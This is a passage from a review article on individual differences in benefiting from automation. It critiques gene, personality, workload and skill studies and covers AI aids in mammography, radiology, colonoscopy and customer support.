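Some of the statistics in the article cannot be right. Parasuraman and colleagues report no significant overall difference in accuracy between the groups, with F = 4.1. The usual threshold for a study of this size is about 3.94, so the difference was just significant (p = 0.046). For decision time with the imperfect aid, they report F = 62.7, p = 0.01 and an effect size of 0.6, but these values are incompatible. An F of 6.27 and an effect size of 0.06 would agree with each other and with the p-value, so the decimal points are probably misplaced.

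The tests of the main result are harder to reconcile. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice, the difference in accuracy between the groups had an F of 13.28. When they included the trials with right advice, they reported an F of 44.19 for the difference between the groups and 49.2 for the interaction between group and advice. Given the averages and the separate tests, neither F could be higher than about 20. The article also reports that the low-enzyme group trusted the aid less on trials with wrong advice, although participants rated their trust only after whole blocks of trials.

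The main finding is still statistically significant despite the errors, since even the smallest of these values, 13.28, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0004. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The groups differed on wrong advice by about 0.7 or about 1.4 standard deviations, depending on which figures are right.

### What extreme groups exaggerate

Testing only people from the two ends of a range is an efficient way to look for an effect, because it maximizes the contrast without testing everyone in between. But it also makes the trait look more predictive than it is in the population. For example, a trait might follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.18 with accuracy when the automation's advice is wrong. If researchers test only the top 50 and the bottom 50 of 795 people, the correlation between group and accuracy will be about 0.35, which is almost exactly what an F of 13.28 implies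 for the DBH study. The trait would appear to explain 12% of the variation when it explains about 3%.

Genotypes don't follow a bell curve, so 0.18 is only a rough guess. Two places in a gene with three possible genotypes each give nine combinations, and Parasuraman and colleagues tested people with the two extreme ones. An employer who used the gene to choose operators would mostly be choosing among people with the other seven, or between them and people with one of the extremes, and the study has no data on how those seven groups perform. The study also reports the tested groups' age and sex but not their ancestry. Gene variants differ in frequency between populations, so two groups chosen for opposite genotypes can also differ in background, which could account for some of the difference in performance.

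Parasuraman and colleagues favour the explanation that the gene affects performance through working memory, but they had no memory scores for these participants. If memory correlates at 0.40 with accuracy when the advice is wrong, and the gene acts only through memory, the gene would have to correlate at 0.45 with memory to produce an overall correlation of 0.18. Two variants of one gene would then account for a fifth of the variation in memory between people, which is hard to believe. Either the gene also affects performance in some other way or the study overestimates its effect.

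### The COMT gene and the record of candidate genes

Two years later, Parasuraman, Kidwell and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Effects of the COMT Gene*, studied another gene that affects dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. It has two common versions, Met and Val, and Met is associated with more dopamine. Ninety-nine people used six unmanned vehicles to destroy enemy aircraft and keep them out of a no-fly zone. They did four seven-minute blocks with 50 enemy aircraft and four with 62.

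In Parasuraman, Greenwood and colleagues' *Neuroergonomics of Skill Acquisition*, the groups did equally well at the start. People with two copies of Met then increased the number of targets they destroyed by 18% over the four blocks. The others did not improve appreciably, which is surprising after almost an hour of practice at an unfamiliar task. Only 16 people had two copies of Met, while 56 had one and 27 had none. People with one copy were no better than those with none at destroying targets, but like those with two copies, they got better at keeping aircraft out of the no-fly zone.

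At most, the experiment shows that some people learned to supervise the vehicles faster. It does not show that they benefited more from an aid, because it did not compare performance with and without automation, or with right and wrong advice.

Both studies tested a candidate gene, which researchers choose in advance based on its known biology. Findings from such studies have often failed to replicate. In the same year as the DBH study, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tried to replicate published links between a dozen gene variants and general intelligence, using almost 10,000 people in three samples. Only one of 32 tests was significant, although they would have expected 10 to 15 if the original findings had been correct. Parasuraman and colleagues noted in their DBH article that meta-analyses had found weak and inconsistent links between COMT and working memory or executive function.

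The reason is much the same as for false alarms. When few of the possible links between genes and behaviour are real, many of the significant ones will be due to chance. Small studies add to the problem. If one variant explains 0.1% of the variation in performance, a study like the one on DBH has about a 9% chance of a significant result even with extreme groups, compared with 5% by chance alone. The few real effects that reach significance in such studies will look far larger than they are.

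DBH may be a better candidate than most because its variants have large effects on the enzyme. But variants that have a large effect on an enzyme in the blood can have only a small effect on behaviour. If the variants correlated at 0.20 with working memory, which would already be remarkable, and working memory correlated at 0.30 with accuracy when the automation's advice was wrong, the correlation between the variants and accuracy would be 0.06. Researchers would need about 2,200 participants, chosen without regard to their genes, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Parasuraman and colleagues asked for replication, preferably in bigger samples, before anyone drew firm conclusions about using genes to select or train operators.

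## Workload tolerance, multitasking ability and stress

Two air traffic controllers with equally good memories can react very differently when traffic builds up. One switches between aircraft without losing track of any. The other can do each part of the job, but forgets to hand off an aircraft when a conflict comes up, becomes anxious, and copes by ignoring everything that seems less urgent. "Workload tolerance" is a convenient name for this difference, but no single test measures it. It combines at least three characteristics: multitasking ability, proneness to stress, and coping style, meaning how a person usually deals with stress.

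Research on automation has paid less attention to stress and coping than to ability. In *Individual differences in human–technology interaction*, Szalma (2009) objected that his field usually assumed a motivated, average operator and treated the remaining variation as error or as differences in ability, skill and experience. He wanted researchers to describe operators' personality, motivation and emotions in as much detail as they describe displays and controls.

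### Measuring the three characteristics

The most direct way to measure multitasking ability is to have people do two tasks separately and then together, and see how much worse they do together. But this drop is a difference between two scores, so it can have the same low reliability as a benefit score. In *One size fits one*, Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues instead gave people different cognitive tasks and treated the processes that the tasks shared as multitasking ability. Such a score is probably more consistent, but anything else that helps with all the tasks, such as motivation or quick reactions, will also raise it. It may also partly measure attention control, since Lee and Engle conclude that multitasking depends more on attention control than on how much people can hold in memory.

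Researchers usually measure proneness to stress as neuroticism, the tendency to become anxious or upset easily. It is one of the five broad traits in the most widely used model of personality, along with extraversion, agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness (the tendency to be careful, organized and persistent). In one short questionnaire measuring these traits, people rate how well each of 40 adjectives describes them. To measure how stressed people are at a particular time, researchers often use the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which has separate scales for distress, worry and task engagement. Task engagement ranges from being tired, apathetic or easily distracted to being alert and motivated.

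Coping questionnaires record whether people responded to a stressful task by concentrating harder on it, dwelling on their feelings, or trying to avoid the problem. Two operators can be equally distressed and cope in opposite ways, so a neuroticism score alone is little help in predicting which tasks an operator will drop. Szalma recommended appraisal theory as one basis for studying emotion at work. According to this theory, stress depends on how people judge their situation, so one person may see a rush of traffic as a threat and another may see it as a welcome change from boredom.

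### Who gains when automation removes work

Automation may help poor multitaskers most because it removes work that they could not keep up with. The opposite prediction is that good multitaskers benefit most because they have enough capacity left to supervise the automation.

An example shows how both could be right. Suppose that handling the traffic by hand requires 100 units of attention a minute, and that a controller who is poor at multitasking has 80 units and one who is good at it has 110. Software then takes over work that requires 40 units, but watching it properly requires 30. Both controllers can now do the remaining manual work, which requires 60. The poor multitasker gains more, because she used to leave a fifth of the work undone, while the good multitasker already did all of his. But she has only 20 units left, too few to watch the software properly, while he has 50. He is therefore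 more likely to notice when it misses a conflict.

In this example, the first prediction holds when the software works correctly and the second when it fails. The good multitasker would gain more overall only if the software's errors were frequent or serious enough to outweigh the relief it gives the poor multitasker.

Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues tested whether multitasking ability changes the benefit of automation in simulated air traffic control. They noted that the few earlier studies of cognitive ability and automation had produced inconsistent results. The earlier researchers also could not explain the relationships they found, because their automation did not assist the ability they had measured. For example, if a memory test predicts who does well with route-planning software, it isn't obvious why. So Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues used automation designed to help with multitasking.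 Participants accepted aircraft, handed them off, detected conflicts and answered questions about the traffic, such as which aircraft was at the same altitude as another.

Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues found that multitasking ability and automation interacted for accepting aircraft and handing them off, but not for conflict detection or situation awareness. Better multitaskers did better on the latter two, but automation improved neither. The interaction therefore appeared only on the simpler, more routine tasks, which matter less for safety than noticing that two aircraft are about to come too close.

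The interaction may also be partly a ceiling effect. In the similar simulation that Griffiths and colleagues used, students accepted and handed off nearly every aircraft correctly, so good multitaskers may have had little room to improve. Response times can improve more, but they also have a lower limit.

Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues concluded that organizations could get more from automation by matching it to people's multitasking ability. They added that capable operators well matched to a task may not need automation, which would make sense if poor multitaskers gained most from it. *Less is More*, Greenwell-Barnden's (2023) doctoral thesis, extends the question to workload and concentrates on low-degree automation, which is a better test of whether automation relieves people than of whether they can supervise it.

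Testing the second prediction requires automation that makes mistakes. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines whether multitasking ability changes both the benefits and the drawbacks of supervising imperfect automation, again in simulated air traffic control. Measuring all five outcomes in the title can separate the two mechanisms. If people benefit because automation relieves them of work, poor multitaskers should have the largest drop in workload and stress when it is introduced. If the benefit depends on spare capacity, good multitaskers should know more about the traffic and respond better to the automation's errors. Trust is harder to interpret because, as with working memory, high trust can reflect either real help or overlooked mistakes.

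### Personality in simulations of unmanned vehicles

Most of the research on personality, stress and automation comes from the University of Central Florida. Szalma and Taylor's *Individual Differences In Response To Automation* (2011) was the first study of how the five broad personality traits relate to people's responses to automation. The researchers had 161 college students look for threats in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. Each student monitored either two or four displays with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. The researchers also varied how well the automation matched changes in task demands.

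The number of displays had the largest effect on the results, and the quality of the automation had no direct effect on workload or stress. Neuroticism and conscientiousness were related to accuracy, but the relationships differed between conditions. Neuroticism was the only trait that predicted how often students agreed with the automation. Szalma and Taylor concluded that designers should consider traits when they choose what to automate and how much.

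That conclusion seems premature. Even if the researchers had varied only the number of displays and the aid's accuracy, each condition would have had about 40 students, and a correlation in a group that size has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. Testing five traits against several measures of performance, workload, stress and coping also creates many chances for a false positive. With ten measures, for example, there would be 50 correlations, and two or three would be significant by chance. If a relationship appeared only in some conditions, researchers should replicate it in those conditions before designers use it.

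Researchers at the same university later tested traits in a longer, more monotonous session, in which 131 students oversaw four simulated drones for two hours. In one task, the students counted green diamonds on a map, and in a harder one they had to tell enemy tanks from friendly tanks that looked very similar. An aid recommended an answer for each image, and the student confirmed it or chose another. The aid was right 60% of the time for half of the students and 87% of the time for the rest.

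The work was easy but tiring, with average workload ratings below 40 out of 100 and a fall in task engagement of 1.3 standard deviations. Students with the poorer aid became much less accurate at identifying tanks during the second hour, then recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. They could see on the map that the drones were approaching the end of their routes, so they had probably lost motivation rather than the ability to do the task. This fits self-determination theory, another theory that Szalma recommended. It holds that people need to feel competent and to have some choice in what they do, and approving a machine's answers for two hours offers little of either.

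Personality was related to how the students felt. More neurotic students were more distressed at the end (a correlation of 0.29) and more worried (0.33), and more conscientious students were less distressed (−0.35) and less worried (−0.22). Extraverts were slightly less engaged (−0.19), perhaps because they get bored more easily. But traits and performance, measured by accuracy, agreement with the aid and neglected images on both tasks, had no more significant correlations than chance would produce. The researchers concluded that their results did not support choosing operators by personality.

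### How neuroticism could affect performance

Neuroticism could still affect performance through distress. An operator who is easily upset may worry about a missed target or an unexpected alarm. While she worries, she has less attention for coordinating her tasks, and she may leave some undone. This would matter most when the work is demanding, because on an easy task she can compensate by trying harder.

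The drone study provides some support for this. More distressed students identified tanks less accurately when the aid was poor but slightly more accurately when it was good, perhaps because extra effort was enough to make up for the distress. Distress was also related to how many images the students failed to open in time, but the published results conflict on the direction. The researchers write that distressed students neglected more images, but their table gives both coefficients a negative sign, which would mean they neglected fewer.

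Even if the text is right, the effect of neuroticism would be very small. If neuroticism correlates at 0.29 with distress, distress correlates at 0.25 with neglected images, and neuroticism acts only through distress, then neuroticism will correlate at about 0.07 with neglected images. A study of 131 people has only about a 13% chance of detecting a correlation that small, but a 94% chance of detecting one of 0.30. The lack of any clear relationship is therefore good evidence against a strong effect of neuroticism but almost no evidence against a weak one.

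The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The students described their distress after the two hours, and the researchers compared it with accuracy throughout the second hour. Some students may have been distressed because they knew they were doing badly. That could also explain why distress was related to lower accuracy only with the poorer aid, since students using it had more errors to correct and more reason to feel they were failing.

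Distress is related to experience as well as personality. In a similar drone simulation, described in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) found that people with more video game experience were less distressed and performed better. Men and women also differed in stress and performance, but these differences were no longer significant after adjusting for gaming experience. An employer who rejected applicants for getting upset in such a simulation might therefore be rejecting people who had never played a similar game.

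### Conscientious operators under pressure

Conscientious people should be good at monitoring automation, because they are more likely to keep checking when nothing seems to be wrong. The same habit could make them underuse accurate automation when they are busy.

Suppose an operator has one minute to judge a set of images with the help of an automated aid. Checking an image takes ten seconds and gives the right answer 95% of the time. Accepting the aid's recommendation takes almost no time and gives the right answer 87% of the time. If there are six images, an operator who checks them all will get an average of 5.7 right, compared with 5.2 for one who accepts every recommendation. If there are ten images, an operator who relies only on her own checks will still average 5.7, because she runs out of time for the other four, while one who accepts every recommendation will average 8.7. An operator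 who checks six images and accepts the aid's recommendations on the rest will do best, averaging about 9.2.

So conscientiousness is a disadvantage only if the operator won't lower her standards when there is too much to do. In Lin's study, conscientious people reported higher engagement and performed better when the task was more demanding, so any time they lost to unnecessary checking did not cancel out the benefit of their effort. Demand also changed how conscientiousness related to reliance on the aid and to neglected images in the tank task. This fits the idea that careful people may change how they work under pressure, but to show that they underuse good advice, researchers would need to compare what each person did with what would have been best at that workload.

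Underuse is hard to measure. In the two-hour study, students agreed less and less often with the aid's advice about the tanks, even when it was right 87% of the time. The researchers had expected tired people to rely on the aid more. They suggested that evaluating its advice felt like an extra task, which people dropped to save effort. But an operator who ignores an accurate aid and judges well for herself will still agree with it most of the time. If tiredness then worsens her judgement, she will agree with the aid less often even though her use of it has not changed. Recording what people look at before they answer would help to distinguish reduced use of the aid from worse judgement.

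Other traits may affect how people use automation they can adjust. In 2012, Brian Kidwell, Parasuraman and two colleagues found that extraverts and introverts used such automation differently. This difference in preference does not show that either group chose the level that suited it best.

### Traits compared with passing states

An operator's condition just before the automation fails may matter more than her personality. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and task engagement 30 times. For each conflict that the automation missed, the researchers averaged the student's two most recent ratings and compared the result with her average for the whole session. These ratings came before the conflict, so poor performance on it could not have caused them, whereas poor performance could have caused the distress scores in the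 drone study.

Griffiths and colleagues report changes in odds, which are easier to understand as percentages. The table shows what a rating one point higher implies for a student who would otherwise have an 80% chance of resolving a missed conflict.

| State | One point above the average student | One point above the student's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | No reliable change | 70% |
| Fatigue | 78% | 74% |
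| Trust in the automation | No reliable change | 84% |
| Task engagement | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Seemingly small differences between students can add up. By the same calculation, a student whose average fatigue was four points higher than another's would have about a 71% chance, compared with 80% for the other student. Task engagement had no reliable effect in the combined analysis, but among students whose software resolved conflicts, responses were about three seconds faster for each additional point of engagement.

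The comparison is somewhat biased against finding an effect of lasting differences between people, because people use rating scales differently. This obscures any real relationship between average workload and performance, but matters much less when researchers compare each student with himself.

The results for passing states have a different weakness, which is that all of the students faced the same six failures and the main analysis did not allow for differences in difficulty between them. If a hard conflict came during a busy part of the session, most students would have reported a higher workload and then missed the conflict, even if the workload did not cause the miss. The fatigue results have the same problem, since fatigue probably rose as the session went on. Researchers could rule this out by giving students the failures in different orders, or by comparing students on the same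 failure.

In the group's previous experiment, workload did not predict performance, and students who trusted the software more than usual were slower to deal with the conflicts it missed. In the new experiment, students who trusted it more than usual resolved more of those conflicts. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better understanding of what the software will do. That is plausible for the students whose software only highlighted aircraft, since the relationship was clear only in that group, but the researchers had not predicted it in advance. A system that steps in when an operator's trust changes would be risky to build until it is clear whether rising trust is a good sign or a bad one.

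Even so, variation within each person limits what any trait can predict. About 15% of the variation in response times was between students, so even a perfect measure of everything that distinguished them could not correlate with a single response time at more than √0.15, or about 0.39. Averaging each person's response times over several failures raises this limit. If *p* is the share of variation between people and *n* is the number of failures, the reliability of a person's average is *np* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*p*). For six response times, the reliability is about 0.52, so the highest possible correlation is about 0.72.

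If a personality trait correlates at 0.30 with people's true average response speed, it will correlate at only about 0.12 with their speed in responding to one failure and 0.22 with their average speed across six. Many studies of traits and automation would be too small to detect either correlation. The weak results for personality may therefore partly reflect how few failures each person faced, and they don't prove that the trait is unimportant. For an employer, even a trait that predicts average performance well may predict poorly how an operator will respond to the one failure that causes an accident.

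Traits could explain more about accuracy, since differences between students made up about 37% of the variation in whether they resolved missed conflicts. Students' average workload, trust and engagement did not reliably explain these differences in the combined analysis, and average fatigue explained only some of them. Neuroticism or conscientiousness could account for part of the rest, but Griffiths and colleagues did not measure personality. A trait might also affect how sharply a person's workload rises when traffic gets heavier, which would make it a cause of these temporary states as well as an alternative explanation for accuracy. Testing this would require measuring traits before the session and checking whether they predict the rises in workload.

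Another obvious candidate is the students' skill at the task itself. Before the main experiment, each student spent an hour judging whether 560 pairs of aircraft would conflict. This gave the researchers a measure of skill without automation, but they did not report the results in their article.

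## Skill and experience at the task

Skill, a seemingly obvious predictor of who benefits from automation, covers three abilities that need not go together. For an air traffic controller, these are finding conflicts by hand, judging whether the software's advice is safe, and knowing the particular software well, including, for example, that it handles climbing aircraft badly. A controller who moves to a centre with different software keeps the first ability and most of the second but loses much of the third.

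Judging advice can be easier than doing the task. An air traffic controller may see that a recommended climb leads into another aircraft, even if she could not have found the best manoeuvre herself. But when the software reports no conflict, she can only check by projecting the flight paths herself, which is the original task. Manual skill should therefore matter more for catching what an aid has missed than for rejecting a bad recommendation.

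Knowledge of the particular system matters most when the system shows little of what it will do next. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced British rail signallers who worked with software that sets routes for trains. The software does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to judge from experience when to step in. They behaved quite differently from one another even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Understanding the automation was the strongest component of their trust, whereas laboratory studies usually find that its competence and dependability matter most. Both results may be right for their settings, because laboratory participants rarely have time to learn how a system behaves, and rail software that often failed would not stay in service.

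### Self-confidence against trust

An operator who can choose between manual and automatic control has to compare how well she would do the task with how well the automation would. John Lee studied this comparison in his 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by Neville Moray, and the two published an article with the same title in 1994. They used a simulated pasteurization plant that people could run by hand or leave to automatic controllers. In general, people used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and took manual control when they were more confident in their own ability. Balfe and colleagues add that people in such experiments also used poor automation when faults made the plant too hard to manage by hand.

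Misjudging their own skill makes operators less accurate only if it changes whether they use an aid. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and three operators all know this. The first is right 60% of the time alone but thinks she is right 85% of the time, so she works by hand and loses 20 percentage points of accuracy. The second is right 90% of the time alone but thinks he is right only 75% of the time, so he uses the aid and loses 10 points. The third is right 60% of the time alone and thinks she is right 75% of the time, so she is overconfident too, but she still uses the aid and loses no accuracy.

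All three operators would get the same score on a trust questionnaire, and a skill test would not distinguish the first from the third. Researchers would have to ask the operators how good they think they are to predict their choices, and measure their actual skill to predict whether those choices improve performance. When skilled people use automation less, that isn't necessarily disuse, since some of them do better without it.

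### Mammograms and the less skilled reader

In the benefit model, less skilled people gain more from an aid if everyone defers to it equally. Breast cancer screening provides a detailed test of this prediction. Software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that trained readers don't overlook them, and a reader decides whether to recall the woman for further examination.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a British study in which 50 readers judged the same 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software and once without, in random order. The original researchers had found no significant average effect and no evidence that the software affected able and less able readers differently.

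Povyakalo and colleagues measured a reader's skill as the share of cancers she recalled without the software minus the share of healthy cases she recalled. A reader who recalls everyone scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software.

With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 0.7 more cancers per reader. The six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers with the software (3.4 to 25.7), or about 2.2 fewer per reader. The table shows how many cancers each group found without the software, and how many the software found on its own.

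| Working alone | Easier cancers found | Harder cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most discriminating readers | 92% | 40% |
| Software | 82% | 27% |

The software was weak where the readers were weak. It correctly marked only 4 of the 15 harder cancers, so on most of them a reader who took the absence of a correct mark as reassurance would have been wrong. That is a failure of reliance, and the best readers had the most to lose from it because they would have found more of these cancers themselves. But when Povyakalo and colleagues looked separately at cancers that the software had failed to mark, they found no significant effect, so this explanation remains a guess. (Their tables also disagree slightly on how many of the 60 cancers the software marked correctly, with 45 in one and 41 in another.)

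The finding about the best readers is less secure than its confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cut-offs for skill and difficulty after seeing where the effects appeared, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They also identified the six best readers from the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so some of the six had probably been lucky. If their whole lead on the harder cancers had been luck, they would have dropped from 40% to about 29% on a second reading without the software, which would account for 11 points of the 14.5-point drop.

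The researchers considered this problem and dismissed it because skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers found. With p = 0.08 and only 50 readers, that result is weak evidence against it. A separate set of baseline cases would have been a better test.

Separate studies by the same group support their broader point without relying on the six readers. These studies used a set of cases chosen to include many cancers that the software marked wrongly, and radiologists detected significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it. The software can therefore help on some cases and harm on others even when its average effect is near zero. Inside Precision Medicine reports that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested newer AI with radiologists of varying experience and found that its suggestions could bias their mammogram readings and make them less accurate.

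### Experience as a substitute for skill

Employers usually know how long someone has done a job but not how well she would do it without an aid. In Yu and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, experience did not help predict who gained from AI. The researchers asked 136 of their radiologists about their years of practice, whether they specialized in the chest, and whether they had used AI tools before. A model combining all three answers divided the radiologists into a group predicted to gain more and a group predicted to gain less. The AI reduced average error by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and 0.09 in the second.

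The radiologists did differ in how much they benefited from the AI. When the researchers divided them by their actual gains, after allowing for measurement error, the upper half improved by 0.47 points and the lower half got worse by 0.36. The size of the AI's error predicted its effect on radiologists' accuracy better than their experience did. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' error fell by about 0.7 points. In the rare cases when it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by almost 17.

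Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, suggest why skill might predict so little about who benefits from AI help. Their experiment, whose data appear to overlap with those of Yu and colleagues, included 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, so most would have done better by adopting its estimates. Yet its help did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated them as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

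Suppose a radiologist starts with a 50% chance that a patient has pneumonia and raises it to 70% after seeing a shadow on the X-ray. The AI also estimates 70%. If the two estimates were independent, their odds of 7 to 3 would multiply to 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both rest on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information and she should stay at 70%.

AI assistance helped the radiologists when they were uncertain and harmed their performance when they were confident. Even an expert is unsure about some X-rays, so a person's general skill may be a poor predictor of when help is useful. The harm also doesn't fit a simple model in which people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, because a confident radiologist would then ignore the AI and not be harmed by it.

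Recent trials of colonoscopy seem to give conflicting results about experience. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may become cancerous. In Pedersen, Mori and colleagues' (2026) *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 Norwegian doctors worked first without the AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the seven who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Among the six who had done more than 1,000, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which was not a significant change.

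All seven less experienced doctors found polyps more often with the AI, but only three of the six experienced ones did. Extra practice may explain some of the rise, because the less experienced doctors did their examinations with the AI about 11 months later, on average, than their first-phase ones. Surprisingly, the less experienced doctors also had the higher detection rate without the AI. They may have looked more carefully, overestimated the size of polyps or had different patients. The trial therefore shows that less experienced doctors gained more, but not that worse doctors did. Among the experienced doctors, unaided detection rates ranged from 12% to 37%.

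A Danish trial used the same AI product as the Norwegian one and also separated experts from non-experts at 1,000 colonoscopies. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a significant gain among experts, who found an adenoma (a common type of precancerous polyp) in 59.9% of patients with the AI and 47.3% without it, but no significant gain among non-experts. Although this looks like the reverse of the Norwegian result, the trial gives little reason to think that experience made a difference in either direction. The rates for all doctors together were 59.1% and 46.6%, almost the same gap as for experts alone. If experts treated similar shares of the patients with and without the AI, the non-experts must also have gained about 12 points, and there were probably too few of their patients for that gain to reach significance.

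### Customer support, where novices gained most

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. As agents chatted with customers, an AI system suggested replies that they could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the system gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

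Agents with the AI resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The increase was 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most skilled and experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months of experience using the AI did as well as agents with more than six months of experience without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the system spread the best agents' habits to the others, which would explain why the best agents gained little from it.

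A larger, randomized experiment found an even sharper contrast. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. About half got an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. The researchers ranked agents by their customer ratings from the previous four weeks. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale in the lowest fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest fifth.

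Chance may have exaggerated both the gain in the lowest fifth of agents and the loss in the highest, since ratings that were low or high partly by luck tend to move back towards the average, with or without an assistant. Comparing each fifth with control agents from the same fifth would remove this bias. But we would then expect the estimated effect in the lowest fifth to be smaller than the rise in its ratings, because similar agents without the assistant should also have improved. Instead, the average rating of the lowest fifth with the assistant rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect. If the analysis compared each fifth with control agents in general, some of the gain and the loss would be due to luck in the earlier ratings.

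Other measures suggest that the loss among top agents is at least partly real. Top agents who used the assistant took longer to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes about the same problem. They also seemed to spend more time in other chats before returning to each customer, though that evidence is weaker. Ni and colleagues infer that the assistant disrupted a way of working that had worked well for these agents.

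The top agents were also hardly better than the lowest-rated agents at judging the assistant's suggestions. They used 19.7% of the suggestions that matched their own final classification of the problem and 15.5% of those that did not, a gap of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points among the lowest-rated agents. A match with the agent's classification is only a rough sign that a suggestion was right, but the result fits the idea that doing a job well and judging an aid well are separate skills.

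None of this shows that novices would gain most from supervising automation in a cockpit or control room. A support agent reads every suggestion before sending it, and a customer will soon point out a bad one. Suppose an assistant lets an agent handle 260 chats in the time that 200 used to take, but spoils one extra chat in every 200. Her manager would probably accept that, but an air traffic manager could not accept one extra missed conflict in 200, however much faster the controllers became. The average number of issues resolved per hour is barely affected by the rare errors that matter most in such work.

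### Learning a task with automation

The abilities that predict performance can change while a person is still learning. In Jipp's *Expertise Development With Different Types of Automation*, 61 people with no experience controlled simulated air traffic over 16 trials, with either information automation or decision automation. Tests measured their working memory capacity and information-processing ability.

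People did better with practice and with decision automation. Information automation alone loaded working memory more in the later stages of learning, perhaps because learners had begun to combine more of the information it gave them. Decision automation was most demanding at the start, when learners had to process more information. Jipp had expected this, arguing that a recommendation prompts beginners to work out the reasons behind it.

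An employer who tested applicants on their first day with decision automation might therefore select people who process information quickly, even though that ability matters less later. With information automation, the same test might overlook people whose good memories would help them after some practice. But Jipp measured how well people worked with automation, so the results don't show how much of the task they had learned to do without it.

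### Losing and keeping skill

People who use automation regularly may get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish endoscopy centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The review notes that the study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients, a seasonal effect or an existing trend could explain the drop.

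The Norwegian trial found no such loss. Its experienced doctors found polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high as before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among these six doctors, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

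The less experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because the share of examinations done by each doctor changed. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. After adjusting for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change in the rate.

They suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors still had AI for some of their examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If doctors search less actively while they are used to having help, they may recover once it is gone for good. That would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw its AI, but not one that worries about the AI missing a polyp or breaking down for a day, because its doctors would still be in the habit of using it.

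Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. Pilots with the same hours in the same cockpit may therefore keep different amounts of skill, depending on whether they keep thinking about the flight.

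People can also learn from using an aid. When the customer-support AI went down unexpectedly, agents were still more productive than before they had first used it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, likewise report better independent work by doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. An agent can learn what a good answer looks like from a suggested reply, whereas a box around a polyp shows a doctor where to look on that occasion but may not improve how he searches.

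Skill is therefore partly a result of using automation, so a score from before an operator started using an aid can become out of date. A new test can also mislead, because the measured benefit of the aid can grow when the operator's own skill declines. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time alone, uses an aid that is right 85% of the time, and adopts its answer in half of all cases. With the aid she is right 82.5% of the time, a benefit of 2.5 points. After a year of regular use, her accuracy has dropped to 75% alone and 80% with the aid. Her measured benefit has doubled to 5 points, although she is doing worse than before and, even with the aid, no better than she did alone a year earlier.

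## Whether the differences are stable enough for selecting operators

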